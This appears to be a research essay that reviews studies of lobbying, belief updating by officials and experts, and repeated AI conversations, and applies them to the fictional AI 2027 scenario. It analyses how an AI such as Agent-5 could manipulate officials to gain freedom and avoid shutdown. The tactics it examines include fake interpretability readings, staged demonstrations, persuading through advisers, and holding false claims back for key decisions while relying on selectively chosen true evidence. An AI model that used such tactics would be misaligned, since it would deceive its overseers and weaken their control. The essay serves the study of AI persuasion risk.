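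The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured agreement by how often each legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among legislators with an average record of agreement, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, but it made little difference among those who rarely agreed with the sponsor. Agreement was not randomly assigned, so something else about these legislators could explain the pattern. The pattern fits a standard prediction in economic models of advice that people learn more from advisers who want roughly the same things they do.

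The briefing on one bill described a serious drafting error in it. The sponsor later corrected the error, but legislators who had heard about it were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than the others, 93 per cent of whom voted yes. This is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out afterwards, and only about 20 legislators had received the briefing. Still, the result suggests that an early warning can reduce support for a proposal even after the problem is fixed.

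Information about voters may be more useful to a lobbyist than information about policy. The survey results that Butler and Nickerson sent to New Mexico legislators changed votes, whereas the college lobbyist's facts about grants did not even produce tweets. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan (2020) in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

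### Lobbying over a meal

The setting of a meeting may matter too. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and three co-authors worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. The firm invited one group to meetings in their Capitol offices and another to meetings in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. Staff sometimes came instead of the legislator. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked for a social media post supporting a state policy.

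The researchers report in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* that support for the policy was more than 25 percentage points higher among legislators in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect in the same experiment at 12 points. The two figures may treat legislators who declined to meet differently, but most accepted, according to the Good Authority article, so this may not explain the whole gap. California has 120 legislators, or about 40 per group, so the margin of error is probably more than ten points either way.

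Camp and colleagues' results rule out even a 12-point effect for any of their lobbyists. Grose and his co-authors suggest that officials have more time and are in a better mood outside the office. Officials may also find it awkward to refuse a small favour to someone across the table, so they might post without changing their opinion. Ordinary office meetings seem to have achieved very little, as in the veterans experiment. The restaurant meetings worked least well on legislators ideologically distant from the interest group.

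### Why companies pay for weak persuasion

If lobbyists change few positions, their clients may be paying them mostly to help legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators. Suppose a legislator who cares about both housing and farming has ten hours a week for policy work. If a housing lobbyist drafts the amendments and gathers the figures, the legislator gets more done on housing without changing their views.

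During the 2009 House debate on health care, more than a dozen lawmakers made statements that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech had written in whole or in part, according to a newspaper report quoted by Bertrand and colleagues. The lobbyists changed what lawmakers argued in public, though they may not have changed anyone's opinion.

This theory predicts null results in experiments like those of Camp and colleagues. Random assignment sends lobbyists to indifferent legislators and opponents as well as allies, and counting supporters doesn't measure the extra work that an ally does. If a lobbyist got a committee chair to spend a month on a bill the chair already supported, the lobbyist would seem to have achieved nothing.

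Lobbyists may also influence which proposals legislators get to vote on. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records of the positions that interest groups took on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups opposed it. It did not seem to win votes on the committees that handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. These are associations, and interest groups may choose to lobby on bills whose fate they can already guess. If lobbying does have this effect, winning over the few people who control the agenda could achieve more than persuading many ordinary members.

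It is usually easier to defend an existing policy than to change it. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected policy issues for four years and found that defenders of the status quo usually won. Researchers at emLab, an environmental research group, found the same advantage in lobbying over Waxman–Markey, a 2009 bill to limit American greenhouse gas emissions. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points.

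Even a tiny effect can be worth paying for if enough money is at stake. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. Only 45 of them became law, and 72 per cent never reached the floor of either chamber. Kang estimated that a lobbying group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody lobbied against it. Since the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, a change of that size would be worth over $6 million, about twice the cost.

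Lobbying by rivals cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects. On average, all lobbying combined changed a policy's chances of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, yet it earned an estimated return of 137 to 152 per cent. These figures depend on a model, because public records show each company's total spending but not its spending on each policy. Kang inferred the split by assuming that companies spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, so the estimated return is not independent proof that companies spend wisely. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang adds that lobbying may also determine which policies Congress considers, an effect the estimates leave out.

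### Would a typical lobbyist be enough in AI 2027?

AI 2027's claim that Agent-5 would need no more political skill than a typical corporate lobbyist looks doubtful if the job is to change officials' positions by giving them information. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, lobbyists with strong relationships in their legislatures asked legislators only to add their names to a bill or post a tweet. The lobbying produced no measurable increase in either.

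But an effect too small for these experiments to detect could still decide a close vote. At the upper end of the confidence interval in the veterans experiment, cosponsorship would rise from 16.3 to 19.2 per cent, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.22. The same multiplier would raise an undecided committee member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 55 per cent. In the earlier example, that shift raised the evenly divided committee's chance of approval from 38 to 50 per cent. Zelizer's briefings multiplied the odds by about 1.8, which would raise that committee's chance of approval to 73 per cent. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same multipliers when a company's leaders and government representatives vote on a dangerous AI. The calculation shows only that null results among mostly uninterested legislators do not rule out a large influence on a divided committee.

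The null results are also less relevant to scenes in which officials only have to continue what they are doing, such as the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 and the President's response to the Chinese treaty offer. The research on the status quo suggests that an ordinary lobbyist could win both arguments. The company might have won them without a lobbyist, in which case these scenes provide little evidence of anyone's power to persuade.

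Agent-5's request for more freedom is harder to classify. Formally it is a change, so a cautious committee could refuse it. But the members already think things are probably fine, and each new permission can look like the next step in a race they have chosen to run. In this they resemble the legislators Zelizer's briefings worked best on, who already nearly agreed with the bill's sponsor. If every permission expired unless the committee renewed it, the committee's sceptics would have the advantage of the status quo.

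Once Agent-5 is advising most of the government, it resembles the caucus staffer more than a lobbyist. It works inside the institution, and officials don't think of it as representing a client. It also does much of their work, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. A senator who uses Agent-5 to draft a bill they already wanted has not changed their mind, but becomes more effective than colleagues who refuse to use it. Officials in AI 2027 also want more time with Agent-5, whereas CREDO's donors had to ask for half an hour of an official's time.

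A stronger objection to the claim is that lobbyists can do very well while losing most of the time. An energy company can profit from raising a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points, even though most such policies fail. By mid-2028 Agent-5 needs the authorities to accept nearly everything it recommends, and some refusals, such as a decision to shut it down, could end its plans. Ordinary lobbyists succeed far less often than that. Agent-5 could improve its odds by recommending mostly what officials already want and waiting for a better moment to ask for the rest, but then its progress would depend on how far the officials' own wishes matched its plans.

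The generals who agree to take humans out of the loop are the hardest case for the claim, because they are reluctant and are being asked to give up an existing safeguard. In Zelizer's briefings and the California restaurant meetings, the people furthest from the persuader's position changed their positions least. But the generals have few ways to check Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons without help from an AI, and no lobbying experiment has tested what happens when officials rely on the persuader for intelligence about an enemy. The scene in AI 2027 depends on the generals believing alarming evidence in a field they know well.

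## How officials and experts change their minds

How far the generals should believe Agent-5's warnings depends on how sure they were beforehand and how reliable the evidence seems to them. Bayes's rule, which showed how much a letter should sway a legislator, can combine the two. Researchers have compared the rule with how policymakers respond to new evidence. Policymakers usually move their beliefs part of the way towards the evidence, and sometimes they change policy too. But experts with settled views on a large, uncertain question have argued with each other for months and hardly changed their minds.

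### Moving someone who is already sure

Suppose an official has to estimate a number, such as how many points a programme will add to the school enrolment rate. After seeing a study, the official's new estimate should lie somewhere between the old one and the study's result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

The weight k runs from 0, for someone who ignores the study, to 1, for someone who adopts its result outright. The formula is k = P² ÷ (P² + E²), where P is the standard deviation of the prior and E is that of the evidence. A standard deviation measures uncertainty. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimate.

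Suppose a study points to a value 10 points higher than three officials expected.

| Official | Standard deviation of the prior | Standard deviation of the evidence | Weight on the evidence (k) | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 8 points |
| Confident | 2.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 points |
| Unsure, but distrusts the source | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 2 points |

The unsure official moves four times as far as the confident one after seeing the same study, and both are reasoning correctly. A persuader would need 16 independent studies as good as the first to move the confident official by 8 points. Sixteen memos about the same satellite photograph would not be enough, because they all rely on the same piece of evidence.

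The official in the last row suspects that the study's author picked favourable figures, and so treats the result as much less precise. This distrust limits the change in the official's belief as much as confidence does for the other official. Such distrust could be one reason lobbyists' research reports had no measurable effect on legislators. Conversely, a persuader can change people's minds by making evidence seem more reliable than it is. If the committee in AI 2027 treats the fake interpretability tool's readings as precise, by this formula even members with firm doubts should change their beliefs a lot.

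### Confidence without familiarity

Policymakers may start out overconfident. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers and "policy practitioners", such as the banks' operational staff.

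Participants imagined a programme of cash payments or school meals in a place where 90 per cent of children were already enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to the programme's possible effects on enrolment, saw invented results from two studies, then assigned the probabilities again. Chance determined whether the results tended to be above or below what the participant had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

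Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, even though they said they knew less about such programmes. As a group they were fairly accurate, since their estimates varied about as much as the results of 36 studies of cash payments. But each policymaker may have been too sure of their own estimate.

According to the formula, people with firmer priors should change their views less. But the policymakers tended to give the new results more weight than researchers and practitioners did, and about as much as ordinary online workers did. The comparison is rough because only about 84 participants were policymakers, but it suggests that an official who is confident about an unfamiliar subject may be easier to persuade than they seem.

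Participants as a whole departed from the formula in two ways. They gave more weight to good news (results better than they had expected), which roughly doubled the odds that a person would put more weight on the new results than on their prior. This difference was small and uncertain among people whose answers implied a weight between 0 and 1. Participants also distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results, though the evidence for this was statistically weaker.

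The errors are modest after a few studies. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of cash payments. The participant would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for someone following the formula. The participant would also be too certain, with a 95 per cent range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

A persuader who chooses which studies to show could do more damage. Suppose 20 small studies of a useless programme produce estimates that each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The most favourable estimate will, on average, show a benefit of about 9 points by chance alone. An official who overlooks the wide confidence interval around that result will be much too impressed by it.

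Participants responded more appropriately to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. They also seemed to care about precision in another part of the survey, where they divided a small sum of real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for the cash payments gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to those payments and 5.7 points more to research.

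### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Few experiments track whether new evidence leads officials to change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two that did, covering 2,150 municipalities in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then learned the result of a real study and guessed again. On average, they moved their guesses about a third of the way towards the study's result. They adjusted less after a second study, as the formula predicts for people who have already learned from one study.

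Individual officials' responses varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent did not move, 43 per cent moved part of the way towards the study's result, 13 per cent moved past it, and 15 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Some of this variation comes from the survey itself, which let officials answer only in fairly large steps, so rounding hid or exaggerated small changes. Still, someone who needs to persuade one particular mayor cannot count on the average response.

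The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another, so under the formula, the ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the officials' prior beliefs should have been 38 times as high for the larger study. It was only about five times as high. The mayors seem to have made the same error about precision as the workshop participants, but they did not favour good news.

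The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite another 937. A local presenter explained what the letters contained and summarised experiments showing that they work. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended.

Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among those whose mayors had not been invited to the session, 32 per cent sent reminders. A mayor's attendance raised the chance that a municipality sent them by about 10 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly zero to 21). Because most invited mayors did not attend, an invitation raised it by an average of only about 4 points.

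That is still an impressive result for a single talk. A conversation with an AI has only a small effect on opinions after ten months, but a mayor has to stay convinced only until the letters start going out, because the policy can then continue even if the mayor forgets the studies. Some of the learning also lasted. Estimates of how well the letters work were about a fifth closer to the figure from the session, and tax officials who had probably not attended also gave more accurate estimates.

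Conditions favoured the presenter, however. Mayors wanted more revenue, the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a municipal association the mayors trusted had organised the session. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked equally well. The talk showed mayors a better way to get something they already wanted, whereas the generals in AI 2027 have to give up a safeguard they value.

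### Explanations that last

Evidence seems to have a more lasting effect on officials who understand where it came from. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) asked officials in American state and local education agencies to predict how charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would affect maths scores in an unnamed city. Nakajima then randomly assigned the officials to see researchers' estimates, other policymakers' predictions or nothing. Officials revised their predictions more in response to the researchers than to their peers.

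Six weeks later, the average official was still putting nearly 20 per cent of the weight on the research and the rest on what they had believed before. The delay makes it less likely that officials were merely repeating a number they had just seen. But the change was large and lasting only among those who had also read a short, accessible explanation of how the researchers produced their estimate.

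A good explanation might work by making the evidence seem more precise, which would lower E in the formula. Honest and dishonest advisers could both use such an explanation. In Nakajima's other experiment, officials sensibly preferred larger studies, studies at several sites and studies from places like their own. But they had no preference for randomised experiments over studies that compare pupils at different schools, even though the effect of richer parents can easily look like the effect of a better school in such comparisons. A large but badly designed study could therefore impress them more than it should.

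### Evidence that suits the other party

Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards the conclusion one wants to reach. More or better evidence could overcome a firm prior belief, but it might not overcome motivated reasoning. Officials showed signs of motivated reasoning when they judged letters they disagreed with, but they seem more open-minded about research.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (2025) describes the results of a test of this on 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors, councillors and school board members. Daniel Bergan, who also ran the New Hampshire letter-writing experiment, conducted the test with three colleagues. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of the four, stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence,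 while liberals tend to favour rent control and cash assistance.

All the evidence was real. The strong evidence for cash assistance came from reviews of American programmes, which found that the payments were not associated with people working less. The weak evidence came from a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

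One step on that scale equals about 17 points out of 100, slightly more than a conversation with an AI moved members of the British public. The comparison is loose, because the topics and questions differed and the officials who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in evidence. But it gives no reason to think that well-supported arguments can't persuade elected officials.

The result is compatible with policymakers' neglect of confidence intervals because the difference between strong and weak evidence was much easier to see here. People can tell without statistics that a news story about one town is weaker evidence than a review of many studies.

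Ideology had inconsistent effects on how officials rated the evidence. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but no more likely to find strong evidence convincing. On cash assistance, even strong evidence persuaded them less than it persuaded others. For the other two policies, ideology made little difference.

A larger survey of state and local policymakers found no sign that party loyalty blocked unwelcome findings. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented officials with established expert findings on three disputed policies: needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops and rent control. Officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence whether the findings were more welcome to Republicans or to Democrats. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues later checked the study in *Reproducing Do Policymakers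 Listen to Experts?* and found it almost perfectly replicable.

Hjort and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief, and found that the Brazilian officials gave slightly more weight to evidence that contradicted their beliefs. But programmes for young children are less divisive than most of the American topics, and none of these experiments involved an issue on which an official's career depended. An official who privately accepts that a policy works may still oppose it to avoid losing a primary election.

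Officials can accept evidence and remain divided. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that American officials had more accurate factual beliefs than the public but were no less divided by party. Suppose Democrats think a policy will cut crime by 50 per cent and Republicans think 10 per cent. A study then finds a 30 per cent cut, and everyone moves a third of the way towards that figure. The two groups now expect about 43 and 17 per cent, so they are still more than 25 points apart even though nobody has resisted the evidence.

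### Are officials different from the public?

If officials and ordinary people respond to messages in the same way, the large public experiments on AI persuasion are also evidence about officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the two groups' responses by collecting 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on the public and on elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. The studies covered 162 treatments, which were messages or other changes that the researchers had randomly assigned. After a correction for the large number of tests, only 19 treatments (12 per cent) had detectably different effects on elites and the public.

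Kertzer's conclusion that elites and the public respond similarly to experimental treatments survived most of the checks in Guntermann and Lenz (2022), *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. But Guntermann and Lenz noticed that most of the treatments did not seem to affect either group, and two groups that both ignore a message will appear to respond to it in the same way. After they removed placebos and other irrelevant treatments and merged similar ones, only 28 of the remaining treatments had a detectable effect on the public, and only 30 on elites.

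Small samples add to the problem. Suppose an experiment has 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, half of each group receives a message, and about half of participants would support the policy without it. The measured effects on officials and the public would have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the message moved the public by 15 points and officials not at all, the experiment would usually find no significant difference between the groups.

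Detectable differences between the effects on elites and the public were much more common when a treatment clearly moved at least one group. They appeared in 19 of the 30 treatments that moved elites (63 per cent) and 12 of the 28 that moved the public (43 per cent), but in only 7 per cent of those that moved neither.

These higher rates probably exaggerate the true differences. Treatments chosen because they clearly affected elites are more likely to be ones where chance inflated that effect, and chance is unlikely to have inflated the effect on the public as well. Guntermann and Lenz also think the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. The question therefore remains open, but this does not show that elites are harder to persuade.

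In one experiment, voters expected candidates who supported political violence to lose votes, while politicians thought that, if anything, supporting it might help. Someone trying to talk politicians out of supporting violence could make progress just by showing them what voters think.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of American leaders and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from who becomes a leader rather than from how leading changes their opinions. Researchers who can't recruit ministers could learn something by testing AI persuasion on people with similar backgrounds. They would still miss the effects of a minister's staff, responsibility for the result and expert knowledge.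 AI's lead over human persuaders was already smaller among better-informed members of the public.

### Experts who argue for months

In most of these experiments, participants were shown a finding and asked for a new opinion within minutes. Elite persuasion often takes much longer, and the other person has time to answer back. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to see what happens when well-informed people argue at length. It ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events.

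*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters, in which the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI, and neither side had materially changed the other's views by the end.

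In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists worked together to find out why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and on video calls, and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

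| Group | Median hours of work | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned specialists | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. In odds, the concerned group's median forecast was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

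The sceptics each spent 80 hours, more than the 60 hours with each official in the earlier comparison of committees and electorates. Those hours included reading and forecasting as well as conversation, but even with that much time, intelligent people may not change their views much. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle.

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. They disagreed mostly about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have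 often driven others extinct.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to a top question would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between participants' views. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views.

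In AI 2027, Agent-4 and Agent-5 control what the committee can see. If committee members share the sceptics' preference for demonstrations, the AI's prototypes and clean safety readings will persuade them more than the worried researchers' arguments. Demanding demonstrations works well against clever arguments, but it is a poor defence when the persuader can stage them.

One reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, because long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. An argument may also fail because its audience is bad at judging such arguments when events have no close precedent.

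Later results give neither specialists nor superforecasters a clear reason to defer to the other group. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than forecasters had expected. People who are hard to persuade are safer from manipulation, but they may also be slow to accept a true warning.

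Minds may be somewhat easier to change in scientific disputes, perhaps because the two sides can run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each theory applied without giving up their own. These are self-reports, and people may not notice how much their beliefs have changed.

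### Advisers and colleagues

In the experiments on policymakers' use of research, the persuasive material came from researchers and human presenters, not from an AI that could answer questions and adapt its case. The officials were mostly local politicians and middle-ranking staff. Their behaviour is therefore indirect evidence about whether an AI could persuade a cabinet minister or a general. Their lower rank may matter less than it seems, because Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in the study.

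Going through an adviser can work better than approaching a minister directly. In an invented example, suppose a minister distrusts a company and would move only 20 per cent of the way towards its position after hearing its evidence. An adviser who starts with the same view but is less suspicious moves a third of the way. The adviser then gives the minister a personal opinion, and the minister, who trusts the adviser, moves 80 per cent of the way towards it. The minister ends up about 27 per cent of the way towards the company's position (1/3 × 0.8), further than if the company had made its own case. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the AI system Agent-5 reaches the President by a similar route.

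Legislators also learn from each other. According to the Niskanen Center, information from Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills spread from the legislators who received them to their office mates. In the same programme, the political scientist Christian Fong said that when a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, colleagues who usually work with that legislator begin to vote with them more often on the committee's subjects. Because legislators save time by following a well-informed colleague, a persuader who wins over one committee member may gain several votes.

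Experts also seem open to this kind of influence. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Learning from peers is sensible if they have judged the matter independently, but not if they have all consulted the same AI.

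## Repeated contact over months: whether influence builds up

An official who consults the same AI every working day for six months talks to it about 130 times. Takeover scenarios such as AI 2027, in which officials spend hours a day with an AI called Agent-5, depend on this kind of contact. Most experiments on AI persuasion test one short conversation between a person and an AI with no shared history. These experiments understate a daily adviser's influence if the effects of separate conversations add up, but may overstate it if people tire of the adviser or learn to distrust it. Several recent studies brought the same people back to an AI repeatedly, though most measured trust, attachment or attitudes to health rather than political opinions.

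### A model of accumulating influence

Suppose each weekly conversation moves an official's opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and 80 per cent of whatever has built up survives until the next week. The total is 5 points after the first conversation, 9 after the second (5 × 0.8 + 5) and 12.2 after the third. After n conversations it is

total = 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.8)

As n grows, 0.8ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 points. At that level the official loses 5 points between conversations, and each new conversation only replaces them.

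Doubling the effect of each conversation would raise the ceiling from 25 to 50 points. Raising weekly retention from 80 to 90 per cent would do the same, because a 5-point weekly gain divided by a 10 per cent weekly loss is also 50. A persuader who has no better arguments can therefore gain just as much by making the effect of the old ones last longer. At 80 per cent retention, about half of the accumulated effect disappears within three weeks if the conversations stop.

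The weekly retention rate of 80 per cent is realistic for the first month, since it leaves 38 per cent of an effect, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. At that rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months, but their later experiments still found about 14 per cent. Part of the effect evidently fades much more slowly than the rest. If 14 per cent of every 5-point effect never faded and these remainders simply added up, a year of weekly conversations would leave a permanent shift of 36 points.

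The model gives impossible results if daily contact continues for long. If 80 per cent of an effect remains after a week, about 97 per cent remains after a day, so an adviser who added 5 points every day would approach a total of 159 points on a 100-point scale. Each conversation must add less as conversations become more frequent, but the model doesn't show how much less.

Repeated arguments could become less persuasive. If each conversation adds 20 per cent less than the one before, the total peaks at about 10 points in the fourth and fifth weeks, then declines because the official forgets more each week than the persuader adds. New evidence would help if the official is bored, but not if they are suspicious and discount everything from the same source. In the worst case for the persuader, the official catches a false claim and returns to their original opinion, or moves even further from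 the persuader's view. The last column of the table assumes a 5 per cent chance of this every week.

| Weekly conversations | Total if each adds 5 points | Total if each adds 20% less than the last | Chance that the official has not caught a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 4 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 81% |
| 12 | 23.3 | 5.2 | 54% |
| 26 | 24.9 | 0.5 | 26% |

Between weeks 12 and 26, even the persuader in the second column gains less than 2 points, while the chance of a clean record halves. A patient persuader would do better to stay honest most of the time and save false claims for important decisions. Presenting only selected true evidence is safer still, since the official can check every item and find no errors.

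There is some evidence that suspicion helps people resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a randomly chosen group saw a general warning before an AI tried to change their minds, and the warning gave them some protection. But a warning just before one conversation is different from suspicion that grows over months, and an official who saw a warning every morning might equally stop noticing it.

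### Experiments lasting weeks

The largest repeated-contact study is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Half of the design covered personal and emotional topics, and the other half covered British policy debates.

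One belief, that AI systems really are conscious, changed only after repeated contact. By the end of the month, people who had talked with the warmer versions held this belief more strongly than those who had talked with the colder versions, by 4.9 points out of 100. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could easily be zero.

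Forgetting could explain part of this difference, because the people with one conversation had had a month to forget it, while the others had just finished their twentieth. If the 0.9 points were the 38 per cent that usually survives a month, one conversation would have produced about 2.3 points at first. Twenty conversations achieved only about twice as much, whereas the simple model predicts about 14 times as much. The estimate is very rough, and people were not randomly assigned to one conversation or twenty, but it suggests strongly diminishing returns. The AI also expressed emotions and described experiences as if it had lived them, and let people draw their own conclusions rather than arguing a case.

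In the same study, people initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. The warmer versions were not clearly more helpful at any point in the month. Giving the AI access to a person's earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful that person found it, although people noticed that it remembered them. If officials respond the same way, the quality of Agent-5's work would matter more than its charismatic avatars after the first few weeks.

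Repetition can also improve one attitude and worsen another, so persuaders who measure only one may miss the harm. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) compared single and repeated exposure to AI-written responses about opioid addiction. Attitudes to treating addiction with medication improved by 6.6 per cent after one exposure and 13.6 per cent after repeated exposure, but attitudes to people with an addiction were worse after repeated exposure than after one.

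*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Hong Kong with adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, 91 of them received a weekly module with a lesson and a chatbot that helped them think through their doubts, while another 86 received weekly links to government websites. The chatbot group ended up readier to get vaccinated and more trusting of the government, by about half a standard deviation, but vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. Because both groups had five weeks of contact, the trial tests what the assistant added to ordinary information. It can't show whether the fifth session added anything to the first.

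In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to the weekly model, 770 Italian adults each talked to the same AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they reported how far it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments. The paper describes the dataset but doesn't analyse whether the changes accumulated. Such an analysis would have to account for heavy dropout, since 2,644 people registered and only 814 finished all four conversations. The AIs had instructions to point out fallacies, not to argue for a fixed position.

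People often stop engaging when they are free to leave. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave 1,294 Chinese parents two weeks' access to a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer. The typical user logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Even so, 7.1 per cent of these parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of parents without the chatbot. Stated willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not change significantly more among parents with the chatbot than among those without it. The chatbot may have helped parents who were already willing to act, as lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them.

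In mass persuasion, a second conversation may be as hard to arrange as the first. An official who needs an AI for daily work will return to it without encouragement, which is probably the largest advantage that repeated contact gives to elite persuasion.

### Whether a good record makes the next claim more persuasive

An adviser who has been right all month might more easily persuade people of something false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some groups and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

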